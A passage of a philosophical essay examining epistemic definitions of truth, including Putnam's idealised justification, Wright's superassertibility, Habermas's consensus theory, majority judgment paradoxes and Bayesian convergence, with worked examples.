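He did not identify truth with what it is rational to accept at the moment. Three thousand years ago it was presumably rational to accept that the Earth is flat, but it was not true, because the Earth has not changed shape since. Alvarado Marambio (2005), in *Teorías anti-realistas de la verdad*, gives another example. One historian has good evidence that Nero started the fire of Rome, because a writer of the period accuses him. A second historian knows that somebody inserted the accusation into the text later for political reasons,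 and has separate evidence that Nero was innocent. Each historian's belief is rational given the evidence they have, so if truth were rational acceptability, Nero would both have started the fire and not have started it. It would also follow that what happened in the first century changed when the first historian learned about the insertion.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam therefore called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability". A statement is true if it would be justified in "epistemically ideal conditions", meaning ideal conditions for finding out whether it is true. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which nobody can build but physicists can approximate very closely. He offered this as an informal explanation, not a formal definition, and he took truth and rational acceptability to explain each other. He added that truth must be stable, so a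 statement would have no truth value if it and its negation could both be justified however good the conditions were.

In 1990 Putnam denied that he had ever meant a single ideal situation in which judges could settle every question, though many readers had understood him that way. An ideal situation for judging whether there is a chair in his study is to be in the study and look, with good light, good eyesight and a clear head. Other claims are best judged in other situations. He now preferred to say only that some situations are better than others for judging a particular claim, and that a true claim could be justified if the situation were good enough.

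He rejected a single ideal situation because judges can verify some claims only by failing to verify others. If they establish that nobody will ever settle whether *p*, for example, they cannot also settle whether *p*. Wright finds this unconvincing because it is a problem only if both claims have truth values whether or not judges can verify them, and someone who ties truth to what judges can find out need not grant that.

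Wright thinks a different objection, developed from an argument by Alvin Plantinga, is more serious. By the conditional definition, the claim that conditions for inquiry will never be ideal is true if and only if judges in ideal conditions would believe it. But those judges would notice that their conditions were ideal, so they would not believe it. The definition therefore implies that the claim is not true and, by the equivalence schema, that conditions will some day be ideal, which no definition of truth should imply.

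Replacing one ideal situation with many does not remove this difficulty. Suppose the study is empty, and a good situation for checking that claim includes standing in the room. A judge who walks in makes the claim false and rightly does not believe it. The definition then implies that the claim was never true, even though the study was empty until the judge entered.

Wright's repair is to move the condition to the front: if somebody were to judge *p* in good enough conditions, then *p* would be true if and only if she believed it. In the example, once the judge enters, the study is no longer empty and she does not believe that it is, so the principle holds. This also deals with the knowability paradox, which concerns truths that nobody ever believes. But Wright acknowledges that the new principle no longer gives an equivalent for "*p* is true", so it cannot be an analysis of truth. It does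 not directly settle whether the study was empty before the judge came in.

By the early 1990s Putnam had given up the idealised account. In his Dewey Lectures of 1994 he discussed the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe", which may be true even if nobody ever establishes it for certain. If it is true, he now thought, what makes it true "is simply that Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". He saw nothing mysterious in people's ability to understand that some killers escape detection. He also discussed a stronger case, the conjecture that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials, which might be impossible to verify even in principle.

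Wright argues that Putnam conceded more than he needed to. A witness in the house would have been well placed to judge the claim about Borden, and we are not in that position only because we happen to live later. Wright's repaired principle allows for truths that we miss through such accidents of time, place or ability. The claim about extraterrestrials is harder to handle. Perhaps a good enough theory of how life begins, together with knowledge of how matter is spread through the universe, would settle it. But if even the best possible theory could be wrong, an epistemic account of truth fails for that claim. Wright's treatment of Borden also doesn't answer Putnam's later remark, because a witness would have seen her do it only if she did, as with the burnt jar.

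### Superassertibility

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposed superassertibility as a successor to Putnam's account. According to the definition Hoffmann quotes in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, a statement is superassertible if people have, or could get, a warrant for it that "would survive arbitrarily close scrutiny of its pedigree". The warrant must also survive any additions or other improvements to our information.

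One can state this more exactly with a set of accessible states of information. Write *s* ≤ *t* when *t* is either *s* itself or an improvement on *s*. An improvement on an improvement is also an improvement. Then

*p* is superassertible if and only if there is an accessible state *s* such that every accessible state *t* with *s* ≤ *t* warrants *p*.

In symbols, with *s* and *t* ranging over accessible states: ∃*s* ∀*t* (*s* ≤ *t* → *t* warrants *p*).

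The definition requires that from some point on the warrant for *p* is never lost. It doesn't mention a final or perfect state, and each state may be open to further improvement. Similarly, nobody can finish calculating the decimals of π, but once a correct calculation has given 1 as the third decimal, no later stage changes it.

The order of "there is" and "every" matters. Suppose historians never run out of new documents to find about the fire of Rome, and each one reverses the verdict on Nero. Then infinitely many states warrant his guilt, but each is followed by a state that does not, so neither his guilt nor his innocence is superassertible. If truth is superassertibility, neither claim is true, which raises the same difficulty as the beans that judges could see only through the glass.

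When the warrant does last, superassertibility behaves much like truth. Hoffmann quotes Wright's list of principles that a notion of truth should satisfy, including that truth differs from warrant, does not come in degrees and does not change with time. In 1050, people may have had a warrant for saying that the Sun goes round the Earth, but the statement was not superassertible even then, because that warrant would not have survived better astronomy.

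The equivalence schema is a harder test, requiring that *p* be superassertible if and only if *p*. Wright argued that superassertibility can satisfy this schema, but Smith, in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*, contends that Wright's proof needs a premise he has not properly motivated.

Alvarado Marambio raises a difficulty about knowledge for both Putnam's account and Wright's. Philosophers who explain truth through verification usually hold that people can in principle know any truth. But on these accounts, knowing that *p* is true requires knowing that no future evidence will undermine the case for *p*, and even a historian with excellent evidence about Nero does not seem to know that. Alvarado Marambio concludes that such accounts work only for judges with extravagant powers. A defender could reply that good evidence for *p* is also good evidence that later inquiry will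 support *p*. For example, someone who sees a chair in good light has reason to expect to see it again on a second look. The reply is fair if knowledge may rest on fallible evidence, but it does not provide the conclusive verification that Alvarado Marambio thinks these theories require.

### What if inquiry branches?

The definition requires a warrant to survive every improvement on the state that provides it, but not comparison with states that other inquirers might have reached instead. A small model shows why this matters.

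Suppose that archaeologists find a scrap of parchment so small that one laboratory test would use it up. Let *p* be the claim that the parchment dates from Nero's reign. A test of the ink would support *p*, and a radiocarbon test would support not-*p*. The laboratory would carry out either test correctly, but one of the results would be misleading. No other evidence bears on the parchment's age, or ever will. The case is plausible in principle. *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility* (Edwards 1996) criticises Wright for overlooking that many tests are not "sure fire" even in ideal conditions.

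The model has these states of information:

- State 0, before either test, warrants neither *p* nor not-*p*.
- States *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on follow the ink test. Each adds to the one before, and all of them warrant *p*.
- States *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃ and so on follow the radiocarbon test. Each adds to the one before, and all of them warrant not-*p*.

Every other state improves on state 0. No *a*-state improves on a *b*-state, or vice versa, because someone who has one test result can never get the other.

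Every improvement on *a*₁ is another *a*-state and warrants *p*, so *p* is superassertible. Every improvement on *b*₁ is another *b*-state and warrants not-*p*, so not-*p* is superassertible too. If truth is superassertibility, both claims are true, and by the equivalence schema the parchment both dates from Nero's reign and does not. The two historians of the fire could resolve their disagreement by comparing notes, but here there is nobody to compare notes with.

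A defender of superassertibility can exclude this result by assuming that lines of inquiry converge, meaning that for any two accessible states, some accessible state improves on both. Suppose that *s* permanently warrants *p* and *t* permanently warrants not-*p*. By the assumption, some state *u* improves on both, so it warrants *p* because it improves on *s*, and not-*p* because it improves on *t*. If no state warrants both a claim and its negation, this is impossible, so at most one of the two claims is superassertible. The assumption doesn't require a final state. It also doesn't guarantee that either claim is superassertible, since the verdict could keep changing forever.

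For the parchment, convergence would require a state that includes both test results and in which one or both of the earlier verdicts lapse. We need a reason to suppose that there is always such a state. A realist who expects inquirers to agree in the end can give one, since the parchment has a single age and good evidence depends on that age. This reason is less useful to someone who holds that the truth about the parchment consists in where inquiry would settle. Peirce called convergence a hope. An inquirer can reasonably hope for it, but it is odd for the consistency of a definition to depend on a hope.

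Another option is to apply Putnam's requirement of stability and say that neither *p* nor not-*p* has a truth value, since both can be justified. But if it is not true that the parchment dates from Nero's reign, then by the schema it does not date from his reign, and the claim that it does not should be true. A third option is to say that *p* is true on one line of inquiry and false on the other, but the parchment's age would then depend on which test a laboratory chose to run.

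Nolt (2008), in *Truth as an Epistemic Ideal*, reaches a more general result using Saul Kripke's semantics for intuitionistic logic, which does without the law of excluded middle. Kripke's models also consist of states of information ordered by growth. Once a state supports a claim, all later states support it too, and a state supports not-*p* only if no later state supports *p*. Nolt uses this framework to represent different conceptions of ideal inquiry and of "fixed" warrant, which inquirers never lose. He finds difficulties with each of the two plausible notions of fixed warrant. He also finds that truth so defined varies with the conception of ideal inquiry, and perhaps with one's standards of warrant.

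The parchment illustrates both kinds of variation, since the verdicts change while the parchment stays the same. If ideal inquirers can run only tests that are possible together, both *p* and not-*p* come out true. If they can somehow run both tests on the same scrap, at most one does. And under a strict standard on which no single test warrants a verdict, neither claim is superassertible on either line of inquiry.

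Some of the difficulties Nolt finds concern the word "not". If "not-*p*" means that nobody could confirm *p*, then the negations of some claims that nobody could refute are true. The number of beans in the burnt jar, for example, would again be neither even nor odd. Nolt argues that if "not-*p*" instead means that somebody could refute *p*, other unacceptable consequences follow.

### Does justification always depend on context?

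Medina makes a more basic objection to idealising justification, using Putnam's comparison with friction. Friction is resistance between any surfaces, and physicists can measure it, so they know what it means to set it to zero. The conditions for justifying a claim have no such common measure. One needs light to judge whether there is a chair in the study, and a proof to judge whether a number is prime. Putnam himself held that there is no general rule for which conditions are better for judging an arbitrary claim, and that what justifies a sentence changes as our knowledge changes.

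According to Medina, anyone who describes ideal conditions has to use the standards of evidence of their own time and place. People with other standards would describe other conditions, and idealising further would only extend each group's own standards. Medina therefore thinks that truth cannot both depend on justification and stay the same in every context, as Putnam wanted it to. Rorty had similarly concluded that "ideally acceptable", in Putnam's account, can only mean acceptable to us at our best.

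Putnam rejected that conclusion, maintaining that whether a statement is warranted does not depend on whether most of the speaker's cultural peers would say it is. Medina replies that this may mean only that the majority's current norms are not final, which Rorty could accept, or it may mean that reasons have an objective order independent of every community, which is a stronger form of realism than Putnam was willing to defend.

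The defender's best reply begins with the point that justification can vary with the subject matter without varying from one judge to another. Chairs and prime numbers call for different methods, but anyone who wants to know whether there is a chair in a dark room needs a light, whatever her culture. Wright proposes that for each claim we start from our present, ordinary understanding of good conditions for judging it, and let science add sources of error that nobody had thought of. Superassertibility goes further, because it requires a warrant to survive scrutiny of its pedigree, which can include criticism of the standards behind it. Under this definition, the astronomers of 1050 could meet their own standards and still make false claims.

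This is a good answer to the charge that truth would be relative to whatever standards people now have. But it requires that some changes in standards be improvements and others not. If an improvement is a change that leads to more true beliefs, the definition is circular. If each community decides for itself what counts as an improvement, the parchment problem returns in a worse form. Suppose two laboratories each have a scrap of the parchment, run both tests and share all their results, but one trusts ink over radiocarbon and the other does the reverse. They have the same information and still disagree, and each could keep refining its methods by its own standards without ever changing its verdict. The defender would then have to assume that standards converge as well as information.

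That is easy to believe about chairs in lit rooms. It is much less obvious for disputed questions about the distant past, where careful, well-informed people may weigh testimony and physical evidence differently. Wright allows that the best case for an epistemic account might cover only some subjects, but the approval formula is supposed to hold for any claim. Medina advises Putnam to keep truth and justification separate and be content with the equivalence schema. One can then say that the parchment either dates from Nero's reign or doesn't, and that the laboratory with the better-justified verdict may still be wrong.

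## Can agreement among judges make a claim true?

The two laboratories that disagree about the parchment share all their results, but neither has to answer the other's objections. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) made answering objections central to his account of truth. In his essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth", 1973) he proposed, on the usual reading, that a claim is true if everyone able to discuss it would come to agree with it in a free and fair discussion. In the approval formula, the judges are all possible participants, and their endorsement is the agreement they reach together.

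Habermas began with what people do when they assert something. Suppose an archaeologist tells a colleague that a parchment dates from Nero's reign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, she tacitly claims that her statement is true, that it is appropriate to make it, and that she is sincere. Habermas called these "validity claims". Her colleague can judge her sincerity by how she behaves, for example whether she would pay the price of a Roman parchment for it. If he doubts that her statement is true, they have to stop relying on it and argue about it, which Habermas called "discourse".

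Melchior (1992), in *Postmoderne Konflikte um den Konsensus-Begriff*, explains why Habermas thinks looking at the parchment can't replace argument. Observations support a claim, but people always have to interpret them and can defend an interpretation only with further arguments. Habermas took his model of an argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The archaeologist might point to a pigment in the ink (her data) and to a rule that inks with this pigment date from Nero's time (her warrant). She might then support the rule with other dated manuscripts (her backing). The backing makes the rule plausible but doesn't entail it, so a good argument need not be a proof.

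Habermas also required that participants be able to question their concepts and their standards for judging reasons. The laboratories would therefore have to argue about whether ink is better evidence than radiocarbon, not just refine their own methods. Any agreement they reached would count only if the arguments alone had produced it.

### The ideal speech situation

Habermas used the term "ideal speech situation" for a discussion in which agreement would be a reliable sign that a claim had earned acceptance. In 1973 he described it mainly in terms of equal chances to speak, including chances to offer interpretations and justifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions that he later singled out as the most important:

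- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out.
- All participants have an equal voice.
- They are free to give their honest opinion, without deceiving others or themselves.
- Nothing in the way the discussion works puts pressure on anyone to agree.

No real discussion fully meets these conditions, and nobody could verify that one did. Habermas replied that people cannot argue seriously without assuming that the conditions hold. For example, someone who learns that her opponent agreed with her only to keep his job stops treating his agreement as a sign that she is right. NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026) mentions the criticism that his theory of communication ignores imbalances of power. That criticism is fair to make of anyone who assumes that actual debates are free, but Habermas's conditions also let people say what is wrong with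 a debate in which the powerful decide who may speak.

The conditions also help the approval formula because they can be stated without using the notion of truth, with the possible exception of the ban on deception. But the astronomers of 1050 could have met all four conditions and still been wrong, because fairness does not supply missing information. Habermas needs the discussion to continue until no new evidence or argument would change its outcome, so his account faces the same difficulties about endless inquiry as Peirce's and Wright's.

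### Do the reasons do the work?

Suppose Anna counts the beans in front of five other people, and all six agree that the number is even. Their agreement is evidence because it is based on the count. It would not have been evidence if they had agreed because it was late and Anna was insistent. Anna would have had the same reason for her belief if she had counted the beans alone. The other five are useful because one of them might notice a bean under the table, but this helps the group find out the number without changing it.

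The main objection to consensus theories is that agreement counts only if people reach it for good reasons, and given those reasons, it is hard to see what the agreement adds.

Habermas might answer that nobody can recognise good reasons on her own. Anna may have miscounted, or she may trust a method that others could show to be worthless, and she learns this by exposing her reasons to criticism. This seems right about how people learn to tell good reasons from bad ones. But if agreement also made a reason good, then any argument that everybody accepted in a fair discussion would be a good one. Six honest people who have watched a fair coin land heads five times might persuade each other that tails is now more likely. Their argument is bad even though nobody lied or put pressure on anyone and they all agree, so the quality of a reason doesn't depend on agreement.

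A defender can say that further discussion would have exposed the fallacy. Perhaps it would, but we expect it to do so because the argument is fallacious.

Lafont (1995), in *Truth, Knowledge and Reality*, makes a related objection to Habermas's thesis that a statement is true when the claim to validity made in asserting it is justified. She uses the traditional analysis of knowledge, according to which a person knows that *p* if and only if:

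1. she believes that *p*;
2. it is true that *p*;
3. she is justified in believing that *p*.

Lafont concludes that Habermas's thesis is either trivial or false, depending on what "justified" means. If a justified assertion is one that expresses knowledge, condition 2 is already part of being justified, and the thesis is trivial because it means only that a statement is true if, among other things, it is true. If a justified assertion is one backed by good reasons, the thesis is false, because people can have good reasons for believing something false.

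Habermas knew that actual and ideal justification differ, and he can say that a statement is true when *ideally* good reasons support it. This blocks the second half of the objection only if ideally good reasons can never support a false statement. He must therefore imagine a consensus that nobody could ever have grounds to revise. Lafont thinks this conflicts with fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs may turn out to be wrong. She also quotes Donald Davidson's suspicion that ideal conditions either leave room for error or are too ideal to have anything to do with human abilities.

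Melchior denies that Habermas was offering a definition. On his reading, the theory describes how people would defend a claim against doubts, and so explains what they mean by calling it true. It doesn't say what truth consists in or provide a test for it. This resembles Misak's reading of Peirce, and a realist could accept it for the same reason. But in 1971 Habermas wrote that the "truth condition of propositions is the potential assent of all others", which sounds like a statement of what it takes for a claim to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Habermas's early statements as unclear on this point.

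### Apel's final consensus and Rorty's audiences

Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017), Habermas's colleague in Frankfurt, accepted the demand for a consensus that could not be revised. He extended Peirce's community of investigators to an unlimited community of everyone who can take part in argument, and defined truth as that community's ultimate consensus. He thought of this consensus as what Kant called a regulative idea, a goal that guides inquiry although nobody can say that inquiry has reached it. He did not predict that people would ever reach it. When two historians argue about Nero, each must suppose that her view could eventually win over everyone.

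The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer objected to defining truth by a final consensus. He agreed that truth requires more than good justification, but he thought the word "true" serves as a reminder that any agreement, however rational, may be mistaken. A final consensus would have to be an exception, and its members would presumably have no way to tell that they had reached it. If they could still sensibly ask whether they were all wrong, then their agreement would not be the same thing as truth.

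Apel can reply that ideal judges could not be wrong, by definition, because they would have heard every argument. But then having all the evidence there could be is what makes their consensus reliable, and the reply doesn't show what their agreement contributes. It also doesn't help with the burnt jar, because no evidence about it is left.

The American pragmatist Richard Rorty saw no use for any idealised audience, because people justify their beliefs to particular audiences and nobody will ever address an ideal one. He accepted that people can sensibly say "That is justified, but it may not be true". Lafont follows him in calling this the "cautionary" use of "true", in contrast with the "endorsing" use. On Rorty's view, the caution is that a belief that satisfies everyone now may fail to satisfy a better-informed audience later.

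Rorty thought the concept of truth needed no theory, so he was not defining truth as agreement. Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, quotes his comparison with the word "danger," which people can use perfectly well without a philosophical theory of what danger is.

The comparison is good, but it does not clearly favour Rorty. Someone who warns skaters that the ice is dangerous means that it may break under them, not that a later, better-informed audience may disapprove of skating on it, although such an audience probably would. Likewise, someone who says that the dating of the parchment is well justified but may not be true means that the parchment may be from another period. Rorty could correctly answer that we would discover this mistake only if somebody gave us better reasons, but the mistake would still be different from its discovery.

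### What Habermas gave up

Habermas soon saw difficulties in his theory, and he never allowed the 1973 essay to appear in English. In *Truth and Justification*, published in German in 1999, he gave up defining truth in terms of ideal consensus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now held that the objective world makes a claim true. Ueda quotes him as saying that truth "transcends justification".

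Habermas looked at how people move between acting and arguing. A woman crossing a bridge relies on it being sound, without thinking about who would agree. If the bridge sways, she may begin to doubt it and talk to an engineer. Once they have settled the matter, she goes back to walking across it. Habermas argued that people who act must treat the world as single, the same for everybody and independent of their descriptions. He was not returning to the correspondence theory, since he still declined to explain how statements match the world. Lafont had recommended in 1995 that he use this idea of a single world, already present in his work of 1981, to explain truth. In her view it explains why truth, unlike justification, has no degrees and cannot be lost.

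He still held that people can test a disputed claim only by giving reasons, and that all experience reaches them through language. He also kept the four conditions of fair discussion, but no longer described them as a situation that real debates should approximate. Participants take these conditions for granted, and if someone finds that a debate violated one, that is a reason to re-examine its result.

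Habermas continued to define moral rightness through ideal consensus. He held that a moral rule is valid if everyone concerned could accept, without coercion, the effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. Whether a rule for sharing water is fair to the farmers along a river may depend partly on what those farmers could accept, whereas the age of a parchment doesn't depend on what anyone could accept. Habermas did not think that moral claims describe an independent world in the way factual claims do, though some philosophers disagree. Even if he is right, his view supports the approval formula only for moral claims.

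Ueda instead reads the later Habermas as holding a revised consensus theory. On this reading, a statement is true only if participants in an actual discussion agree that it is justified, their agreement brings some of their shared background beliefs into the open, and the agreement as a whole captures the objective world reliably. The last requirement brings in the independent world that Habermas's new position relies on. Taken literally, the first requirement implies that no statement about the number of beans in the burnt jar is true, since nobody ever discussed how many there were. The encyclopedia's reading avoids this result and fits better with the remark that truth transcends justification.

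### Three judges and an "and"

So far, agreement has meant unanimity. Requiring only a majority would be less demanding, but majority approval does not obey the laws of logic. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a trader signed a contract (*p*) and whether she delivered the goods late (*q*). She loses the case only if both are true.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | accepts | accepts | accepts |
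| Ben | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Clara | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each of the three judges is consistent, but two accept *p* (the trader signed), two accept *q* (she delivered late), and two reject "*p* and *q*". If truth were majority approval, it would be true that she signed and true that she delivered late, but false that she did both. By the equivalence schema, she would have signed and delivered late, and would not have done both. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the "discursive dilemma".

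The contradiction can still arise if a larger majority is required. Suppose 100 judges consider 100 claims, and each judge rejects exactly one claim, a different one for each judge. Every claim then has the approval of 99 judges, but no judge accepts all the claims. With *n* judges and *n* claims arranged this way, each claim gets (*n* − 1)/*n* of the votes. This fraction approaches 1 as *n* grows, so any threshold short of unanimity fails for some group of judges.

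Unanimity works better with "and". If all the judges accept *p* and all accept *q*, and each of them accepts what follows from her own beliefs, then they all accept "*p* and *q*". But unanimity fails with "or". Anna, Ben and Clara all accept that the trader signed the contract or delivered late, but they don't all accept that she signed, and they don't all accept that she delivered late. If truth were unanimous approval, it would be true that she signed or delivered late, while neither claim was true on its own. By the schema, she would have done at least one of these things, although she had done neither. Defining truth this way would also let a single dissenter stop any claim from being true, however poor her grounds.

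These difficulties disappear if ideal judges are consistent, give a verdict on every question and never disagree. A majority verdict is then the same as a unanimous one, but it is also the same as any single judge's verdict, so the other judges are unnecessary. Something must also ensure that the judges never disagree. Habermas could not rely on fair discussion alone, because on his own account most arguments make their conclusions plausible without proving them, and careful people can differ over how plausible they find the same argument. If the judges always agree because each has enough evidence and skill to get the answer right, their agreement is a result of their being right.

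### Can a majority be expected to find the truth?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that may seem to give majorities more authority. It applies to a jury that answers a yes-or-no question, when the jurors judge independently and each is right with the same probability. If this probability is above one half, a majority of several jurors is more likely to be right than a single juror, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

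Take 11 jurors who are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right when at least 6 of them are. To find the probability of this, one adds up the probabilities that exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 jurors are right:

Σ (*k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*) ≈ 0.753

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of 11. The majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, although each juror is right only 60 per cent of the time. With 101 such jurors, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

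The theorem also applies when jurors are more often wrong than right. If each of the 11 jurors is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 25 per cent of the time, and a larger jury does even worse. Jurors can easily be this unreliable if the question is misleading. Most people who have never studied probability think that tails is "due" after a run of heads, and polling more of them would not improve the answer.

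Condorcet's theorem cannot provide a definition of truth, because the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are already defined as how often a juror's verdict matches the truth. If we defined the right answer as whatever the majority says, the majority would be right every time, even if the jurors knew nothing. Eleven people who each toss a coin to decide how to vote would each agree with the majority about 62 per cent of the time. By this definition, they would be right more often than the 60 per cent credited to the competent jurors, although they did not look at the evidence. The definition also removes the difference between good and bad juries. In juries of eleven, jurors who are right with probability 0.6 and jurors who are right with probability 0.4 agree with their own majorities equally often, about 65 per cent of the time.

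The theorem also conflicts with Habermas's account, because it requires the jurors to judge independently, whereas he wanted participants to influence each other by argument. After a long discussion, all 11 jurors may rely on one witness whom they found convincing, and their 11 votes may then provide little more evidence than one.

### Learners who come to agree

A theorem published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 concerns agreement that nobody has to negotiate. Imagine two people who watch the same endless series of observations and revise their opinions by the rules of probability. They may start with very different opinions, but they agree about which events have probability zero. Blackwell and Dubins proved that each of them should then be certain that their forecasts will come together. Write P and Q for the two learners' probabilities and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ for what they have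 observed so far. With probability 1, by the lights of either learner, the largest difference between

P(*A*, given *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and Q(*A*, given *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ),

over all events *A* in the series, shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

For example, three people might estimate the probability that a coin of unknown bias will land heads on the next toss. Anna starts as if she had already seen one head and one tail, and Ben as if he had seen eight heads and two tails. Both use the proportion of heads so far, including these imaginary tosses, so they begin at 0.5 and 0.8. After 10 real tosses with 7 heads, Anna's estimate is 8/12, or 0.67, and Ben's is 15/20, or 0.75. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, their estimates are 0.700 and 0.701. Clara is certain from the start that the coin is fair. Unlike Anna and Ben, she gives probability zero to a long-run proportion of heads near 70 per cent, and her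 estimate stays at 0.5 whatever happens.

The theorem gives part of the convergence that Peirce hoped for. It shows, without assuming a final state of inquiry or an ideal speech situation, that differences in initial opinion need not last. But both learners have to see the same evidence, which never happens in the two lines of inquiry about the parchment. The theorem also covers only events that the series of observations would settle. If Anna and Ben disagree about the number of beans in the burnt jar, and nothing they ever observe bears on it, they can disagree forever.

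Even if judges converge, their shared view may be false. Suppose a hidden machine makes a coin always alternate between heads and tails. Anna and Ben both started out certain that each toss is independent of the others. They therefore give probability zero to endless alternation, and no number of tosses will make them notice it. After 1,000 tosses, Anna puts the probability of heads at 0.500 and Ben puts it at 0.503. They agree almost perfectly that the next toss could go either way, but it is certain to be heads. Discussion might help if somebody suggested looking for a pattern, but their growing agreement gives them no reason to look.

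The same theorem shows when a learner's forecasts will approach the real probabilities. Let P be Anna's opinions, as before, and let Q be the coin's real probabilities. If every event to which Anna gives probability zero really has probability zero, then her forecasts will, with probability 1, come to match Q. This condition fails for the machine, because she gives probability zero to the alternation, which is certain to occur. Whether the condition holds depends on the coin, and Ben's agreement with Anna can't show that it does.

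## Can the ideal conditions be described without relying on truth?

Anna's forecasts match the coin's real probabilities only if her starting opinions leave room for what the coin really does. Every version of the approval formula needs a link of this kind between the judges and what they judge. Brentano looked for it in self-evidence, Peirce and Wright in inquiry, and Habermas in fair discussion. In the formula itself, the phrase "under ideal conditions" has to provide it. Anyone who offers the formula as a reductive definition must therefore describe some conditions, call them *C*, and the description has to meet two demands:

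- It must guarantee the right verdict, so that a judge in *C* endorses *p* if and only if *p*.
- It must not rely on truth, either openly or through words such as "correct", "error" and "knowledge", which people normally explain by means of truth.

Either demand is easy to meet if one forgets the other.

### Evidence, bias, method and competence

Ideal judges should presumably have all the relevant evidence. They don't need to know everything, since an archaeologist's shoe colour has no bearing on the age of her parchment. But a fact seems to be relevant to *p* if it bears on whether *p* is true, which would make the definition circular. William Alston raised this objection in 1996. He held that grounds justify a belief only if they make it likely to be true, so we can't use justification to explain what truth is. The objection has some force. A widow may take comfort in believing that her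 husband died without pain. Her comfort is a reason of a sort for believing it, but it isn't evidence, and the obvious explanation is that comfort is no guide to whether the belief is true.

A defender can try to explain relevance through probability instead. A fact *e* is evidence for *p* if

P(*p*, given *e*) > P(*p*).

Suppose that it rains on 3 days in 10, and that the barometer falls before 8 in 10 rainy days but only 1 in 10 dry ones. Then

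P(rain, given a fall) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77,

which is well above 0.3, so a falling barometer is evidence of rain. The word "true" does not occur in this explanation. Leaving it out is fair, because by the equivalence schema evidence that it is true that it will rain is simply evidence that it will rain.

Whether this helps depends on what the probabilities measure. If they measure how confident the judge is, then tea leaves are evidence for anyone who trusts them. If they measure how often rain follows a falling barometer, the definition relies on a connection between air pressure and rain that holds whether or not anyone judges that it does. The defender has then avoided the word "true" by treating some facts about the weather as a realist would, and it is hard to see why tomorrow's rain should be a different sort of fact. She might instead say that the probabilities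 measure rational support, a relation that differs from both confidence and frequency and that nobody can explain further. That takes justification as primitive, which has its own problems.

Ideal judges should also be free from error and bias. An error is a false belief, so "free from error" plainly relies on truth. "Free from bias" looks more promising until one asks what bias is. Statisticians define the bias of a measuring instrument as

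average reading − true value.

If a kitchen scale shows 502 grams on average for 500 grams of flour, its bias is 2 grams. The defender could replace the true value with the average reading of other scales. But if damp has affected every scale in the kitchen in the same way, a scale that is off by 2 grams will seem unbiased. People can share an error too. Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), observes that on a dark night he might mistake a horsey-looking cow for a horse, and that nothing would prevent 17,000 people like him from doing the same. If being unbiased meant agreeing with the others, none of these people would be biased.

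Another option is to list the things that distort people's judgment. For example, when Putnam described a good look at the chair in his study, he ruled out drugs and hypnosis. Such a list need not mention truth. But hypnosis belongs on it because hypnotised people can be wrong about chairs, and someone with no notion of being wrong about a chair would not know what else to add.

Requiring the judges to use reliable methods also relies on truth, because a method's reliability is the share of its verdicts that are true. Repeatability is not enough, since a stopped clock gives the same answer every time. Requiring the method's predictions to succeed still relies on truth, because a prediction of rain succeeds if it rains, and the judges would have to be right about whether it did.

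Describing competence also relies on truth, because a competent birdwatcher calls a bird a magpie when it is one. An examiner can certify her with a written test, but needs a list of the right answers to mark it. Some philosophers whom Boghossian discusses count conditions as good when a person's cognitive mechanisms work as they evolved to work. This description doesn't mention truth, but a mechanism can do its biological job and still produce false beliefs. An animal that flees from snake-shaped sticks wastes a little energy, while one that ignores a snake may die, so natural selection can favour a mechanism that produces many false alarms.

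### Whatever it takes

One description is certain to meet the first demand: ideal conditions are whatever conditions guarantee a correct verdict on *p*. The word "correct" makes the circle obvious, but removing it does not help. Suppose the defender says only that the judges endorse *p* exactly when *p*. The approval formula becomes

*p* is true if and only if judges who endorse *p* exactly when *p* would endorse *p*.

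Leaving aside claims that the judges' own presence would affect, judges like these would endorse *p* if and only if *p*. The formula therefore shrinks to

*p* is true if and only if *p*,

which is the equivalence schema, and the judges have dropped out.

Wright points out that even an extreme realist can accept conditions described as "whatever it takes" to judge correctly. He compares this to the case of an omniscient being, who believes every truth and no falsehood. If there were such a being, it would believe that the number of beans in the burnt jar was even if and only if the number was even. Realists and atheists can both accept that, but it doesn't explain what truth is. Wright therefore asks for a "constructive" description, which builds on people's ordinary idea of good conditions for judging and never appeals to whatever would make the judge right. He admits that this is vague.

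The definition of an ideal gas in physics is a good model of a constructive description. Boghossian, following Jerry Fodor, notes that nobody knows everything that would happen if a gas were ideal, but people do know that its volume would vary inversely with the pressure on it. A defender of the approval formula can likewise be ignorant of many details about her ideal judges without giving up the formula. But physicists define an ideal gas without mentioning this law, as a gas whose molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another except when they collide. If they had defined it only as a gas in whatever state makes volume vary inversely with pressure, the law would be beyond dispute, but nobody would learn anything about gases from it.

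### A thousand hours in the archive

Ideal conditions can be described without relying on truth if the judges are given 1,000 hours, every existing record, and unlimited power to calculate, as long as "record" covers every document and physical trace, whether forged or genuine. The hours can then be measured with a clock and the records listed in an inventory.

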